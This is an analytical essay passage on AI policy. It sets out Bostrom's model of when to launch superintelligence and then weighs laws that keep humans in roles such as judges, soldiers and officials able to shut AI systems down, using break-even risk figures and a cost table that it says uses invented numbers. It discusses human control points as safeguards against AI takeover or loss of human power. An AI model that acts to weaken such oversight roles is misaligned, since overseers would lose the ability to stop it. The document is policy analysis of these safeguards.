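The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped draw attention to the dangers of advanced AI. His more recent paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares the risk that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone with the deaths that developing it sooner might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might develop cures that would save many of them.

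In the simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without the AI. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching the AI immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

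Bostrom's later models let safety improve during the wait. Suppose that each year researchers cut the risk by a tenth and about 2.5% of the population dies. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of work raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10% that easily outweighs the deaths. If the risk starts at 5%, the chance of success rises only from 95% to 95.5%, so waiting loses more people than it saves. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends a delay of 9.4 years at a starting risk of 50%, eight months at 20%, and none at 5%.

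If safety doesn't improve at all, waiting only adds deaths, and in the model it is best to launch even at a 95% risk. But when Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year, the centuries of extra life count for much less, and at a 50% risk it is best never to launch unless safety improves.

Bostrom generally favors developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study.

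The analysis counts only people alive today, which leaves out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born. Bostrom said in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this view all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the work as a case for accelerating AI in *Full speed ahead* and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

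Most human-role mandates, such as a law requiring a human judge, wouldn't delay the cures that Bostrom has in mind. The deaths count against a mandate only to the extent that it slows medicine, for example by making a scientist approve every step of research that software could run alone.

### Objections to the insurance argument

Critics can point out that a patient's death during a delay is also irreversible. The OECD chapter finds a similar problem in climate policy, where waiting avoids sinking money into the wrong investments but allows irreversible warming. The deaths a mandate causes therefore count against it. Arrow and Fisher accepted this kind of weighing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote them as saying that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

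A mandate can be justified even if it causes deaths, but its defenders have to say what it protects. A national rule that kept driverless cars from covering a tenth of the miles driven in the United States could cause about 1,800 extra deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is $18 billion, or 0.06% of American output. Just to offset those deaths, each year of the rule would have to cut the chance of a permanent 20% loss of output by 0.3 percentage points. Requiring human taxi drivers seems unlikely to do that, but requiring human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, might.

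Another objection is that p, the chance that delegating particular tasks to AI would cause lasting harm, is a guess. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but that is a different probability. Repealing a mandate also relies on a guess, though, which is that p is low. A break-even figure at least shows how high p would have to be for the mandate to be worth its cost.

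A more worrying problem is that a tiny probability (p) of an enormous loss (L) can justify almost anything. Opponents could use the same argument against a mandate by claiming that it might delay the AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Defenders of mandates should therefore explain how delegating the role to AI would lead to the harm, and name early signs that would make them raise or lower their estimate.

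A token reviewer makes e close to zero, so no estimate of p or L can justify the mandate. The effect can even be negative if the public believes someone is checking and stops worrying. Defenders of mandates can answer this objection only by choosing roles in which a refusal has consequences.

Waiting also has little option value if people can learn only by using AI. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but they question how much is needed. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a field contains oil, but it can start with a few exploratory wells, and separate research can often answer questions about environmental damage. A mandate can likewise allow limited trials, an approach that models of learning about AI also support. If people learn nothing even from trials, only the insurance argument remains, and in the earlier example that argument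 requires a p of 21% instead of 5%.

### If other countries don't wait

Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, or tempt governments to cheat on an agreement. Mandates could have the same effects, but how much that matters depends on where the harm would fall.

If the danger is that a government stops needing its own citizens, a country can protect itself alone, because its human judges and soldiers can still refuse unlawful orders whatever its neighbors automate. If the danger crosses borders, as with an AI system that attacks other countries' networks, restraint in one country removes only part of it. Suppose a country is responsible for 30% of the worldwide risk, and half of the activity its mandate prevents moves abroad. Even a mandate that works perfectly at home then removes only 15% of the risk (e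 = 15%). With b at 1%, L at 20% and no chance of reversal, the break-even p rises from 5% to 33%.

Foreign competition can also raise the cost of a domestic mandate. An insurer that must have a person review every claim may lose customers to a foreign rival, and a country that grows more slowly may lose influence over international rules. In the military, requiring a person to approve a rare decision, such as whether to begin an attack, reduces output little, but requiring approval of every shot at an incoming missile could lose a battle. A military mandate may therefore need different rules for attack and defense.

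### A few powerful roles or millions of reviewers

Some roles are at points of control, where a refusal stops something that would be hard to undo. These include officers who authorize force, judges who can order a prisoner's release, and officials who can shut down the AI systems that run essential services. Routine reviewers, such as people who approve insurance decisions, are far more numerous but have much less power.

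Nobody has measured how much risk either kind of role removes, so the comparison below uses invented numbers. One mandate keeps 50,000 people at points of control for $200,000 each a year, and the other keeps 3 million routine reviewers for $80,000 each. Both mandates last ten years in a $31 trillion economy. In both cases, p is 5% and the chance of reversing the harm is 50%.

| | Points of control | Routine review |
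|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $100 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Risk it must remove if the harm costs 20% of income a year for 20 years | 3% | 77% |
| Risk it must remove if the harm costs 5% of income a year for 20 years | 13% | More than all of it |

These reviewers would have to remove 24 times as much of the risk to be equally good value, whatever p and L are. That seems unlikely, because an insurer can easily work around a reviewer who refuses. Routine review may still be worthwhile where it corrects enough mistakes.

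The comparison leaves out some costs of requiring humans in the powerful roles. Human judges may decide worse than software, as many bail judges did, and those errors should be counted in b. A court could reduce them by letting software handle ordinary cases and reserving for judges the power to hear challenges. But then the country would also have to pay to keep its judges in practice.

A small group is also easier to bribe, threaten or replace than a large one. Secure tenure would help, as would requiring several people in different institutions to agree before an irreversible action.

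Even well-protected officials can't replace all the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Millions of workers can strike for higher pay or a new government, while 50,000 officials can mostly just refuse to carry out orders. Routine review wouldn't necessarily preserve the power to strike either, since a government facing a strike could suspend the review requirement.
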